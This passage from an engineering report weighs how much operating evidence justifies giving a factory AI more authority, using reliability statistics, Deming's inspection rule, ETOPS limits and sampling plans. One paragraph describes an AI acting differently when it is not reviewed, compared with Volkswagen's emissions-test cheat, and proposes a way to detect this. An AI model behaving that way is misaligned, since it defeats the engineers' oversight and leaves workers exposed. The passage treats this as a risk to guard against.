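For accidents caused by a design defect, the number of designs tried matters more than the hours of operation. If an AI designed one line layout in three months, its record covers only one design, however long the line ran. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a series of independent attempts with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other evidence, the next attempt has a chance of success of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). They apply the formula to methods of developing software, but it also fits Wei's six-month test, which might contain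 two or three complete loops from prototype to production. Two successes give a 75 percent chance for the next loop, and three give 80 percent.

### A comparison with industrial safety standards

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 1, the lowest, a function that operates continuously may have a dangerous failure rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour. SIL 4, the strictest, requires a rate at least 1,000 times lower.

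A company would need 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show from operation alone that a system has fewer than one per 100,000 hours. That is about 34 years on a single line, and three months is less than 1 percent of it. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above one in 1,000 hours "low reliability", and three months without a dangerous failure isn't enough to rule out a rate that high.

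SIL 1 is a useful yardstick here, but it shouldn't be required of every AI decision. The levels apply to functions that protect people from harm, such as the over-temperature cutout on the soldering oven. A poor recipe usually ruins a batch of boards, which a factory can tolerate far more often than an injury. If the cutout is independent of the AI, the AI's decisions don't all have to be as dependable as the cutout. A manufacturer also doesn't have to wait 34 years to meet the standard, because it sets requirements for how engineers design and check a safety system as well as for its failure rate.

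Stricter reliability targets are harder to prove directly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, yet also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Butler and Finelli calculate an extreme case, a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

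### Why fixing faults doesn't remove the problem

Correcting each fault as it appears can make a system more reliable, but the improvement may take much more testing. Littlewood and Strigini examine test data from a command-and-control system whose developers corrected faults this way. After 40 failures and 6,380 time units of testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054 units. The system failed a little over a quarter as often, but only after nearly twelve times as much testing.

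Common faults show up first. Once engineers have removed them, the remaining faults are rarer, so each takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A factory AI can improve quickly in its first months and then more slowly, so its early progress is a poor guide to how soon it will reach a strict target.

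A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the changed program for a long time without trouble. In this respect, an accident followed by a fix is worse than an interruption to the three-month clock, because the earlier months were recorded on the system before it was changed. They count as evidence about the changed system only to the extent that the company can show the fix did no harm.

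If a company adds a second AI to check the first, it still has to measure the pair together, which takes as many decisions as measuring a single system. Multiplying their separate error rates is valid only if the first AI's errors are no harder than average for the second to catch. In that case, if the first is wrong in 1 percent of decisions and the second misses 1 percent of errors, one wrong decision in 10,000 gets through. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and two AIs trained on similar data may well struggle with the same ones.

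### What the record has to assume

A clean record in stage 2 reflects the work of both the AI and the engineers who review its every proposal. Suppose the engineers catch 90 percent of the dangerous proposals, and each one they miss causes an accident. If the record can't rule out a rate of one accident a month, it also can't rule out ten dangerous proposals a month. Without the reviews, the same AI could then cause ten accidents a month. To judge the AI alone, the company needs a measured detection rate, or at least a count of the dangerous proposals that engineers refused.

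#### The same AI

The record also has to come from the AI that will receive the authority. At Liveline's average rate of retraining, one version of a controller lasts about four weeks. Four weeks without an accident can't rule out a true rate of more than three accidents a month. A three-month record would cover about three versions, and their results could be combined only if there were good reason to think that each version was at least as safe as the last. The same problem arises with language-model agents whenever a supplier replaces the underlying model.

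An AI can also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen designed its diesel cars' software to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution during them, but an AI could change its behaviour without anyone intending it. If it learned from proposals that engineers reviewed, it may have learned what reviewers object to, and its decisions could change once nobody reviews them. Reviewed decisions would not reveal this, however many there were, but a company can look for it by removing signs of the review from the AI's inputs and checking whether its proposals change.

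#### The same work

New products and materials change the work. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 soldering recipes without a serious error, 950 for familiar boards and 50 for boards with unfamiliar components. The upper limit on its overall error rate is 0.3 percent, but for the unfamiliar boards it is about 6 percent. If unfamiliar boards make up half of next quarter's recipes, they alone could produce an overall error rate of nearly 3 percent. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo show how to recalculate the limit when the mix of cases in operation differs from the mix in the tests. Their method requires a company to record the type of each case, which a single approval rate leaves out.

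This assumption would be especially doubtful for Wei's universal line. The line makes prototypes and new machines, so its next job is likely to differ from its last.

#### Separate trials and prompt results

The simple formulas also assume that each decision is independent of the others. If the AI sends the same recipe to the oven for 100 identical batches, the company has tested one recipe 100 times and should not count this as 100 independent decisions. Salako and Zhao (2022) show how to build doubts about this assumption into the calculation. They derive cautious limits for a system with no observed failures and apply them to a protection system in a nuclear power plant.

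Finally, a few months of operation can only reveal errors that show up in that time. A weak solder joint may fail a year later, when a customer is using the product. If a machine the factory designs for itself in the first month develops a fault in the tenth, a three-month record won't include it. Wei warns that defects in such machines could spread inside the factory without an outside supplier's quality checks to stop them, and he proposes periodic checks by external assessors.

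### Using what engineers already know

All the calculations so far assume no prior knowledge of the AI. Engineers usually have some, from testing it in simulation, reading its code and seeing similar systems at work. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with the operating record, but the result can depend mostly on what the engineers believed beforehand. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours must have believed the chance was almost that high before the test began.

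*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a more practical approach. The claim covers only a limited future period, such as the next three months, and the prior is a single number, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. For everything else, the method assumes the worst case that fits the operating record.

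If 67 of 100 AI systems that look equally good before operation have no dangerous fault, the worst case for the other 33 is a fault rare enough to stay hidden for three months but common enough to cause trouble in the next three. In that worst case, each faulty system has a 45 percent chance of getting through any three-month period without the fault appearing.

1. After three months, all 67 sound systems and about 15 of the 33 faulty ones have a clean record, so 82 remain.
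2. After three more months, about 7 of those 15 are still clean. Together with the 67 sound systems, this makes 74.
3. The chance that a system with three clean months has three more is therefore 74 ÷ 82, or about 90 percent.

With no prior knowledge, the forecast was 50 percent. The improvement comes from the engineers' initial 67 percent confidence, and a company that wants a more ambitious forecast must begin with more:

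| Future period, compared with the clean past | Prior needed for 90% confidence | Prior needed for 95% | Prior needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |

The top row suggests a sensible way to extend authority. After five clean months, a company with a 50 percent prior could be 95 percent confident in the next month, then recalculate as the record grows, without ever having to claim that the AI is safe indefinitely.

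The future period is measured in total operation across all lines, so expansion uses it up faster. Suppose one line has run cleanly for three months and the company wants equal confidence in three more months of operation. Ten lines would complete that much operation in about nine days. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues recommend that a company control how fast it expands. They developed the method for self-driving vehicles and consider it especially suitable for small numbers of machines that do well-understood work in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory.

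#### Where could the prior come from?

A very simple device could plausibly have no dangerous fault at all, but this is much less plausible for a large learned model. Bishop and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker belief, that the chance of an accident on each decision is below some tiny value. Whether this belief is reassuring depends on the number of decisions. Suppose engineers are confident that the AI causes an accident in at most one decision in 100,000. At 20 decisions a day, the chance of an accident in three months is then at most about 2 percent, which might be acceptable. At 1,000 decisions a day, it could be 60 percent, so the belief offers little reassurance.

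Engineers can also be badly wrong before operation begins. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy it. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even intensive and expensive analyses of this kind are often wrong. A company should be able to explain the basis for its 67 percent, and people who don't benefit from the promotion should question it.

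One accident proves that the system isn't free of dangerous faults, so the method's confidence that it is drops to zero. Bishop and colleagues consider that a reasonable response early on and leave the case of a few accidents to later research. In a staged handover, a company can use the calculation to support a cautious promotion, but not to work out how to rebuild confidence after an accident.

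### Getting more evidence from the same months

#### Pooling several lines

Ten lines that run the same AI for three months accumulate 21,900 hours of operation. If none of them has an accident, the upper limit for each line falls from one accident a month to one every ten months. The limit for the ten lines together is still one a month, because there are ten times as many lines. Pooling is most useful for judging one more line of the same kind. About 137 lines running for three months would match the 34-year comparison.

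Lines grouped together have to be alike in ways that affect safety. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so a company has to rely on judgement. Ten ovens with the same model, alloy and type of board are a reasonable group, but an oven and a packaging robot aren't, even if one AI controls both. Jarmak likewise doesn't count a coding agent's record in one class of action towards its authority in another.

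Lines that share a model also share its faults. If a software update fails when the clocks change, all ten lines fail on the same night. Their combined operating hours would have made them look more reliable than they were, because none of those hours included a clock change.

#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI receives live data and drafts decisions, but engineers or the existing controller keep control of the equipment. The AI can't cause an accident, so a company can try it on every line at once and collect thousands of decisions before giving it any authority. Yokogawa did something similar when it checked its controller on live data before letting it move the valves.

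When engineers don't follow the AI's proposal, nobody learns what it would have done. Suppose the AI proposes running the oven five degrees cooler, the engineer leaves the temperature alone, and the boards come out well. The AI's setting might have worked equally well or ruined them. Engineers can solder a few spare boards at the proposed setting, or test it in a digital twin, but they can't do this for every disagreement.

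Shadow running is also easier for the AI than controlling the line, because engineers keep correcting the process and every reading comes from a line they have kept under control. An AI in charge has to deal with the results of its own earlier settings, and a small error can grow from one decision to the next. Shadow running is therefore better at finding bad proposals than at proving that the AI can run a line alone. It is especially useful for comparing a new version with the current one, because both can receive the same data and engineers can concentrate on the cases where the two versions differ.

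#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused an accident but didn't, such as a dangerous recipe that an engineer refused or an overheated zone that the cutout shut down. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. If a factory has no accidents and 20 near misses in a quarter, its engineers know little about the accident rate, but they can estimate the near-miss rate fairly well, at between 12 and 31 a quarter.

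To forecast accidents from near misses, the company would also need to know what share of near misses end in an accident. If it is one in 100, 20 near misses a quarter suggests an accident about every 15 months, but if it is one in 1,000, the interval is more than 12 years. Bishop and colleagues describe this link between early warning signs and actual safety as a major concern for self-driving vehicles, and there is no obvious reason it would be easier to establish for a factory. A rising count is still a good reason to delay a promotion, but a falling count is less reassuring because people may have stopped reporting. It is therefore better to log near misses automatically.

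The company also has to count the right events. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had used injury rates to judge the safety of the process, and that the refinery's rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. Injury rates mostly reflect common events such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow. BP had better evidence from the tower's 17 start-ups in the previous five years, most of which had involved abnormally high pressures or liquid levels, but it had not investigated these as near misses.

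An accident count could mislead a factory with an AI in the same way. Suppose the AI overheats the oven four times in three months and the cutout switches off the heaters each time. The factory has had no accidents, so it passes that part of Wei's gate. A record of cutout trips would show that the AI made four dangerous decisions and that a separate device prevented the damage.

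## Where should a threshold come from?

A sound threshold depends on how much damage a wrong decision does and how often people get the same decision wrong today. Wei bases his thresholds largely on what AI and other systems have achieved elsewhere, which doesn't show what error rate is acceptable in a particular plant. Even within one plant, an error rate of 15 percent can be acceptable for one kind of decision, while the limit for another might be 0.05 percent.

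### The sources behind Wei's numbers

Wei cites laboratory pass rates from IMR-LLM, a system that plans work for groups of industrial robots. He also cites past factory projects and the takeover rates of other autonomous systems, but doesn't show how any of the three leads to 80, 85 or 5 percent.

*IMR-LLM* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and programs the work of factory robots, and tests it on 50 manufacturing tasks in 23 simulated scenes that production-line designers adapted from real industrial sites. A language model splits a written instruction into operations such as transport, welding and polishing, assigns each operation to a robot, and decides the order of operations on each workpiece. A conventional scheduling algorithm then decides which operation goes first when two need the same robot or machine. The language model then writes a program for the robots,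 guided by a tree of standard steps that the researchers checked by hand.

| Task | Success with GPT-4o | Success with Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, up to 5 operations | 90% | 100% |
| Up to 3 robots and 10 operations | 87% | 87% |
| Up to 7 robots and 24 operations | 68% | 60% |

Nearly all the reported success rates fit a split of 10, 15 and 25 tasks. If that is the split, GPT-4o succeeded in 39 of 50 tasks, or 78 percent. Wei's 80 and 85 percent are close to that, but the bottom row matters most to a company that designs whole production lines, and there both models fall well short of Wei's figures.

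The scores also measure the whole system, including the conventional scheduler. When Su and colleagues let GPT-4o decide the order of operations by itself, its success on the hardest tasks fell from 68 percent to zero. Wei cites IMR-LLM as evidence that language models can write control scripts in everyday language, but the programs in the test were in Python. The only trial on real equipment was one transport task with three robot arms, and the researchers checked it in simulation first. Wei says it is unknown whether the results will carry over to a factory.

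A success rate also treats all failures alike. A task counted as a success only if the robots completed every operation on the best possible schedule, so a correct but slow plan failed. About three quarters of GPT-4o's failures on the hardest tasks were programs that couldn't run at all. These would do little harm, because a simulator would stop them before a robot moved. A program that runs but welds a bracket in the wrong place would do much more. A 32 percent failure rate could therefore be a minor problem or a serious one, depending on the kind of failure.

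Even a perfect laboratory test would not show where to set the threshold, because a pass rate describes the AI, while the acceptable error rate depends on the plant. A threshold taken from laboratory scores would rise if next year's model scored 95 percent, and would have been lower if the current one had scored only 60 percent, but a ruined batch of circuit boards would cost the same in both cases.

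Wei's other two references are weaker still. The length of past projects, such as the gradual automation of production lines at the robot maker FANUC, can help a company estimate how many months a stage will take, but not how many errors it can tolerate. He gives no figures or citation for takeover rates, which have the same weaknesses as California's disengagement counts.

### When does review stop paying for itself?

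Quality engineers have dealt with a similar question for decades: when should a factory inspect the parts it buys? The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a rule in *Out of the Crisis*. It needs three quantities:

- **p** is the average share of incoming parts that are defective.
- **k₁** is the cost of inspecting one part.
- **k₂** is the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a defective part.

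Either way, the factory has to replace each defective part, at a cost of k. Inspecting everything therefore costs k₁ + pk for each part on average, and inspecting nothing costs p(k₂ + k). The replacement cost cancels out, which leaves a simple comparison:

- If p is below k₁ ÷ k₂, inspect nothing.
- If p is above k₁ ÷ k₂, inspect every part.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a defective circuit later cost 30 dollars, so testing would break even at a defect rate of 0.30 ÷ 30, or 1 percent. Only about 1.5 in 10,000 circuits were defective, so the company lost almost 30 cents on each one it tested. With 60 circuits in a set, that came to nearly 18 dollars per television, almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells an example with the opposite result.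 Checking a department store's transaction costs 25 cents and correcting a mistake later costs 500 dollars, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.05 percent. One transaction in 1,000 is wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should check them all.

The rule is to inspect every part or none because, with a steady defect rate, each inspection saves the same amount on average. If inspecting one part is worth the cost, inspecting the next one is too.

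#### Adding reviewers who miss things

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. Engineers who review an AI's proposals miss some, so the rule needs their detection rate, d. If e is the AI's error rate, L is the loss from a wrong decision that goes ahead and c is the cost of one review, then reviewing a decision saves e × d × L on average. Review pays for itself while

e × d × L > c

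and it stops paying when the error rate falls below

e* = c ÷ (d × L)

Suppose an engineer's review of a soldering recipe costs 50 dollars, a wrong recipe that reaches the oven costs 10,000 dollars, and reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong recipes. Review then saves an average of 7,000 dollars per wrong recipe, so the threshold is an error rate of 50 ÷ 7,000, or about 0.7 percent (one wrong recipe in 140). At an error rate of 15 percent, dropping review would save 50 dollars per recipe but add an average of 1,050 dollars in losses.

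The threshold depends heavily on the loss:

| Loss from a missed error | Error rate below which a 50-dollar review stops paying |
|---|---|
| $200 | 36% |
| $476 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 7% |
| $10,000 | 0.7% |
| $100,000 | 0.07% |

A 15 percent error rate is therefore acceptable on cost grounds if a missed error costs less than about 480 dollars, or around nine and a half times the cost of a review. Some factory decisions meet this condition because their errors do little damage and the company can undo most of it. If the AI runs two non-urgent orders in the wrong sequence, the line may need one extra changeover. If it orders cleaning supplies a week early, the company has to store them for an extra week. If it sends a good board for a second inspection, somebody loses a few minutes.

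But this works only if the review is expensive enough. If a planner can judge the sequence of two orders at a glance, using 5 dollars' worth of time, the loss must stay below about 48 dollars.

Giving the AI more equipment also lowers the threshold. If the same recipe goes to ten ovens instead of one, an error could ruin ten batches before anyone notices. L rises from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars and the threshold falls to 0.07 percent, although neither the AI nor the decision has changed.

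#### What the formula leaves out

Awkwardly, the formula sets a more lenient threshold when reviewers are worse. If they catch only 14 percent of wrong recipes, about the share that testers caught in Anthropic's coding exercise, review costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate falls below 3.6 percent. The calculation is correct, because a review that finds few errors is worth little. But it shows only that this review wastes money, not that the AI is good enough to do without one. The company should try to improve the review before abolishing it.

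Reviewers also refuse a share f of good proposals, which costs time and may lead to a worse decision. If each of these refusals costs R, review pays only while

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × f × R

With f at 5 percent and R at 200 dollars, the threshold for soldering recipes rises from 0.7 to 0.86 percent. This correction is small when errors are expensive, but it can matter as much as the cost of the review when errors are cheap.

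Rare, large losses are a more serious problem because they don't show up in an average. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong recipes cost 1,000 dollars each, and the hundredth leads to a product recall that costs 901,000 dollars. The average is 10,000 dollars, so the threshold is still 0.7 percent. But at that error rate, a recall happens only about once in 14,000 recipes, and a company that estimates L from a few months of records will probably see none. It will then put the loss at 1,000 dollars and the threshold at 7 percent, ten times too high. Even with the right average, a small company might not survive the recall, so it has good reason to set a stricter threshold than the formula gives.

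Some losses are hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls Deming's formula "logically unimpeachable" but objects that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Deming largely agrees, writing that repairs are only a small part of the cost once a defective product reaches a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost through dissatisfied customers. A company can still calculate the threshold for a low and a high value of L. If a wrong recipe costs between 5,000 and 50,000 dollars, the threshold lies between 1.4 and 0.14 percent. An AI with an error rate of 0.1 percent passes at both thresholds and one with 3 percent fails at both, so the company needs a better estimate of L only if the AI's error rate falls between them.

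Deming also sets aside defects that no affordable inspection can find, such as flaws in chrome plating that customers discover months later. The weak solder joint belongs in this group. When d is close to zero, review is never worth its cost under the formula, but the joints still fail. Deming advises improving the process so that the defect doesn't occur. At the oven, that might mean preventing the AI from setting the peak temperature below a minimum.

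The formula does not work for decisions that can hurt people. If L includes a price for an injury, the company will drop review whenever reviewing costs more than the injuries it prevents. Few employees would accept that as a safety policy, and the law may not allow it.

#### Dropping review without losing sight of the AI

Deming would let a factory follow the rule "inspect nothing" only if past results show that the defect rate is steady and low enough, and even then it should keep looking at some of what arrives. Near the break-even point, inspecting everything costs about the same as inspecting nothing, so he would inspect everything because it produces information fastest. Likewise, it makes sense to check every decision made by an AI whose error rate is near the threshold.

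An AI that has just had an update, or that receives a stream of unfamiliar products, may not have a steady error rate. Deming passes on a rule by Joyce Orsini for suppliers whose quality swings unpredictably:

- If a missed defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, inspect everything.
- If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, test 200 items from each delivery. Use the rest without inspection if the sample has no defects, and otherwise inspect the rest too.
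- If it costs less than 10 times as much, inspect nothing.

A wrong recipe costs 200 times as much as a review, so engineers would review 200 recipes from each batch. This works only if the AI can prepare a large batch before any of it takes effect, such as the recipes for a new product range. It doesn't work for setpoint changes that take effect one at a time, because there is no batch to sample beforehand.

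Once errors are rare, inspecting a sample mainly provides information and prevents very few errors. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered 3 defective parts in a million. A daily delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no defects. To raise that to 99.9 percent, the buyer would have to inspect 760 of the 1,000. Baudin recommends simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices built into the production line, because they check every part without adding labour. Software can do the same for an AI's recipes by comparing every proposed temperature with the limits for the solder alloy. Each check costs a fraction of a cent, so the software pays for itself even if the AI almost never makes a mistake.

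### How much risk can the plant tolerate?

Where people could be hurt, a company can decide how much risk is tolerable and derive an error rate from that. Aviation regulators similarly link authority to measured reliability for twin-engine aircraft.

If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft stops over an ocean, the other has to keep running until the aircraft reaches an airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, therefore applies special rules to twin-engine airline flights that go more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine (*AC 120-42B*, 2008). The rules are called ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes. The FAA began to allow such flights in 1985 and says it controlled and monitored them carefully (FAA, 2003).

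The rules limit how often engines may shut down in flight, and the limit gets stricter with distance:

| Permitted flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Equivalent to one shutdown in |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 to gain approval | 20,000 engine-hours |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 engine-hours |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 engine-hours |

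The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the 120-minute requirement, and a separate FAA regulation sets the rates fleets must maintain at the longer distances. That regulation also tightens the 120-minute limit to 0.02 once all operators have made the corrections the approval requires.

The evidence has to come from the worldwide fleet. Before approval, a combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service, and the FAA looks at its average shutdown rate over the past 12 months. The FAA may accept fewer hours if other factors compensate, such as experience with the engine on another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must come from the aircraft being approved. At a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, 250,000 hours would include 12 or 13 shutdowns, so the FAA can estimate the rate from actual shutdowns. Three accident-free months on one factory line provide only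 2,190 hours and no events from which to estimate a rate.

#### Why the limit gets stricter with distance

A rough calculation shows the principle, although it isn't the FAA's own derivation. Let λ be the shutdown rate per engine-hour, T the length of the flight and t the time needed to reach an airport on one engine. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is about 2λT, and the chance that the other then stops on the way to the airport is about λt. The chance of losing both is therefore about

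2λT × λt = 2λ²Tt

For an eight-hour flight up to two hours from an airport, with 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, this gives one double failure in 12.5 million flights. At up to three hours from an airport, the figure would worsen to one in about 8 million. Engines that meet the 0.02 limit would improve the three-hour figure to one in 52 million.

Keeping the risk constant when the distance grows from two hours to three would require a rate of about 0.041, so the formula explains why the limit tightens but not the FAA's exact figures. The formula also assumes that the engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines would make a double failure much more likely.

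A low shutdown rate is not enough for approval. The aircraft also needs reliable backup systems, according to AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which wrote the programme into regulation and expanded it, lists running out of fuel, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure among its safety reasons. Defense Daily reported that the fleet was achieving a shutdown rate of about 0.01, half the 0.02 limit for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport. On eight-hour flights, a rate of 0.01 means one engine shutdown in roughly 6,200 flights.

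#### Applying the method to a factory

Suppose an AI writes control scripts for the robot that unloads the oven. A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody reaches in, protects the staff. An injury then requires both a dangerous script and a failure of the curtain. The highest acceptable rate of dangerous scripts is

e_max = R ÷ (N × q)

where R is the tolerable number of injuries a year, N is the number of scripts a year and q is the chance that the curtain fails when someone needs it. If the company tolerates one injury in 10,000 years from this cause, the AI writes 200 scripts a year and the curtain fails once in 1,000 times, the limit is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or one dangerous script in 2,000.

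This assumes that each dangerous script puts a person in the robot's way once before someone corrects it. If a script does so ten times before anyone notices, the limit is one in 20,000. Without the curtain, it would be one in two million. The curtain therefore provides most of the protection, and the calculation holds only if the curtain is independent of the AI. If the AI's scripts can also switch the curtain off, for example during maintenance, one bad script can remove both protections.

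The company still has to choose R, and it can't do so by calculation alone. Even at one injury per hazard every 10,000 years, a plant with 100 such hazards would expect an injury every century, and a group with 50 such plants would expect one every two years. The employees who work beside the robot have a strong claim to help choose R. The company could start from the risk they already face when engineers write the scripts, but it would need to know how often engineers get them wrong.

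### How well do people make the same decision?

Engineers make mistakes too, so demanding perfection from an AI can keep a worse decision-maker in charge. Wei compares the AI with people only in stage 4, where its results must match those of the best human-run plants in the industry. Those plants may have newer equipment or easier products, which would improve their results no matter who made the decisions. It is fairer to compare the AI with engineers on the same decisions in the same plant.

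A company could measure its engineers' error rate on soldering recipes like this:

1. It selects 200 boards from past production, with the usual mix of routine and unusual ones.
2. Each engineer writes a recipe for every board, working alone and under normal time pressure. The AI receives the same information, and nobody sees anyone else's recipe.
3. Technicians solder trial boards with each recipe and test the joints, including an accelerated ageing test for joints that might fail later. Where trial boards are too expensive, they use a simulation that they have checked against real results.
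4. If a result needs human judgement, the judges don't know who wrote the recipe, and they record their verdicts before discussing them.

The last step matters more than it may seem. Deming warns that consensus is fatal to visual inspection, since two inspectors may agree only because one fears the other or feels incompetent. A junior engineer who has to judge a senior colleague's recipe is in the same position.

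An error rate taken from production logs can be too low or too high, though it would be easier to get. Engineers often repair a poor recipe during the first few boards without recording an error, so their logged error rate is lower than the true one. The most experienced engineers usually get the hardest boards, so they may appear no better than beginners.

#### Average, best or worst?

Suppose five engineers take the test and get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 percent of the recipes wrong. The average is 5 percent. The company could set the AI's threshold at any of three levels, with quite different results if the AI only just passes and then writes all the recipes:

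| The AI must match | Highest error rate | Effect on wrong recipes, if the engineers each wrote the same number |
|---|---|---|
| The worst engineer | 11% | More than twice as many |
| The average | 5% | No change |
| The best engineer | 2% | 60 percent fewer |

The right comparison depends on whose decisions the AI will take over. If it replaces only the engineer with the 11 percent error rate, perhaps on a night shift, an AI with an 8 percent error rate is an improvement. If it replaces all the engineers, the company should weight each engineer's error rate by the number of recipes they write. If the best engineer writes half the recipes and the other four share the rest, the current error rate is about 3.9 percent. An AI with a 4.5 percent error rate would then make production worse, even though its error rate is below the engineers' simple average.

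Choosing the best engineer as the standard is cautious, but the best result is partly luck. If all five engineers had a true error rate of 5 percent, the luckiest would typically score about 3 percent on 200 recipes. A second test on new boards would show how much of the 2 percent is skill.

The company should also compare the worst mistakes. An engineer who gets a recipe wrong is usually off by a few degrees. An AI with the same error rate might occasionally choose the temperature for a different alloy. Five engineers also tend to make different mistakes, while an AI can repeat one mistake on every line it controls. Equal error rates can therefore lead to very different losses, which is a reason to record the cost of each error as well as the number of errors.

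An AI that is as accurate as engineers may still need review. If engineers get 5 percent of new recipes wrong, and review is worth its cost whenever the error rate is above 0.7 percent, then the engineers' recipes need review and so do the AI's. The fair standard for an AI that works without review is the error rate that remains after engineers have checked one another's work.

### Three decisions in one plant

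The three methods can produce very different thresholds, and a company can use the strictest one that applies to each decision class. In this invented example, reviewers catch 70 percent of errors in all three classes.

| | Sequence of non-urgent orders | Recipe changes for familiar boards | Scripts for the unloading robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost of one review | $10 | $50 | $400 |
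| Loss from a missed error | $95 | $10,000 | $20,000, and possibly an injury |
| Limit from cost | 15% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Error rate today, after any checks | 20% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Limit from tolerable risk | None | None | 0.05%, for dangerous errors |
| **Threshold** | **15%** | **0.4%** | **0.05%, for dangerous errors** |
| Error-free decisions needed as evidence | 20 | 750 | 6,000 |
| Time to collect them | Less than two days | Nine months | 30 years |

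Cost sets the threshold for sequencing orders. Planners get 20 percent of these choices wrong because urgent orders keep arriving, so an AI that is wrong 15 percent of the time is an improvement. It also costs little to leave unsupervised.

For recipe changes, the current error rate is the stricter limit. On cost alone, the company could accept 0.7 percent. But the 10,000 dollars don't include business lost when customers quietly go elsewhere. Since nobody can reliably estimate that loss, the company decides that the AI must not ship more bad boards than its engineers do now.

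For the robot scripts, the limit based on tolerable risk is nearly 60 times stricter than the one based on cost. The company can't show that an AI meets the stricter limit by watching it work, because it would have to observe 6,000 scripts, which would take 30 years. It needs either other evidence, such as simulation tests of every script, or better physical protection, so that a dangerous script is less likely to hurt anyone. Until it has one of these, engineers should keep reviewing the scripts, even if the AI has qualified to sequence orders by itself.

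Zheng and colleagues apply the same principle to ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant, where individual workflows with limited, reversible effects can gain more authority as automatic checks improve.

A single limit of 15 percent for the whole plant would suit the sequence of orders. In the other two classes, it would allow 150 wrong recipes a year instead of 4, at a cost of 1.5 million dollars. It would also allow 30 faulty robot scripts a year, and the company wouldn't know how many of them could injure someone.

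## How can authority be widened in steps and taken back?

A company can review only a share of the AI's decisions, cut that share while the AI does well, and return to full review when a fault appears. Quality inspectors have used such rules since the 1940s, with formulas for calculating how much review a rule requires and how many faults it lets through. Taking authority back completely is harder, because a fallback controller or an engineer must be ready to do the work, and engineers who stop making a type of decision can get worse at it.

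### Dodge's plan: full review, then a sample

The American statistician Harold Dodge published his continuous sampling plan in 1943, for products that come off a line one at a time. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, reviews the plan and its many successors. Applied to an AI's proposals, it has three steps:

1. Engineers review every proposal until *i* in a row are sound.
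2. They then review only a fraction *f*, chosen at random. The rest take effect without review.
3. When they find a fault, they correct it and go straight back to step 1.

Suppose *i* is 100, *f* is 10 percent, and the AI gets 2 percent of its proposals wrong. Engineers need 327 proposals on average to see 100 sound ones in a row, because each fault restarts the count. Sampling then lasts 500 proposals on average, and engineers review 50 of them. They therefore review 377 of the 827 proposals in an average cycle, or 46 percent. The 450 they skip contain 9 faults, so about 1.1 percent of all proposals take effect with a fault.

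For any fault rate *p*, the average share reviewed, F, and the average share that passes with a fault are:

F = f ÷ (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Share passed with a fault = p(1 − F)

| AI's fault rate | Share reviewed | Share passed with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
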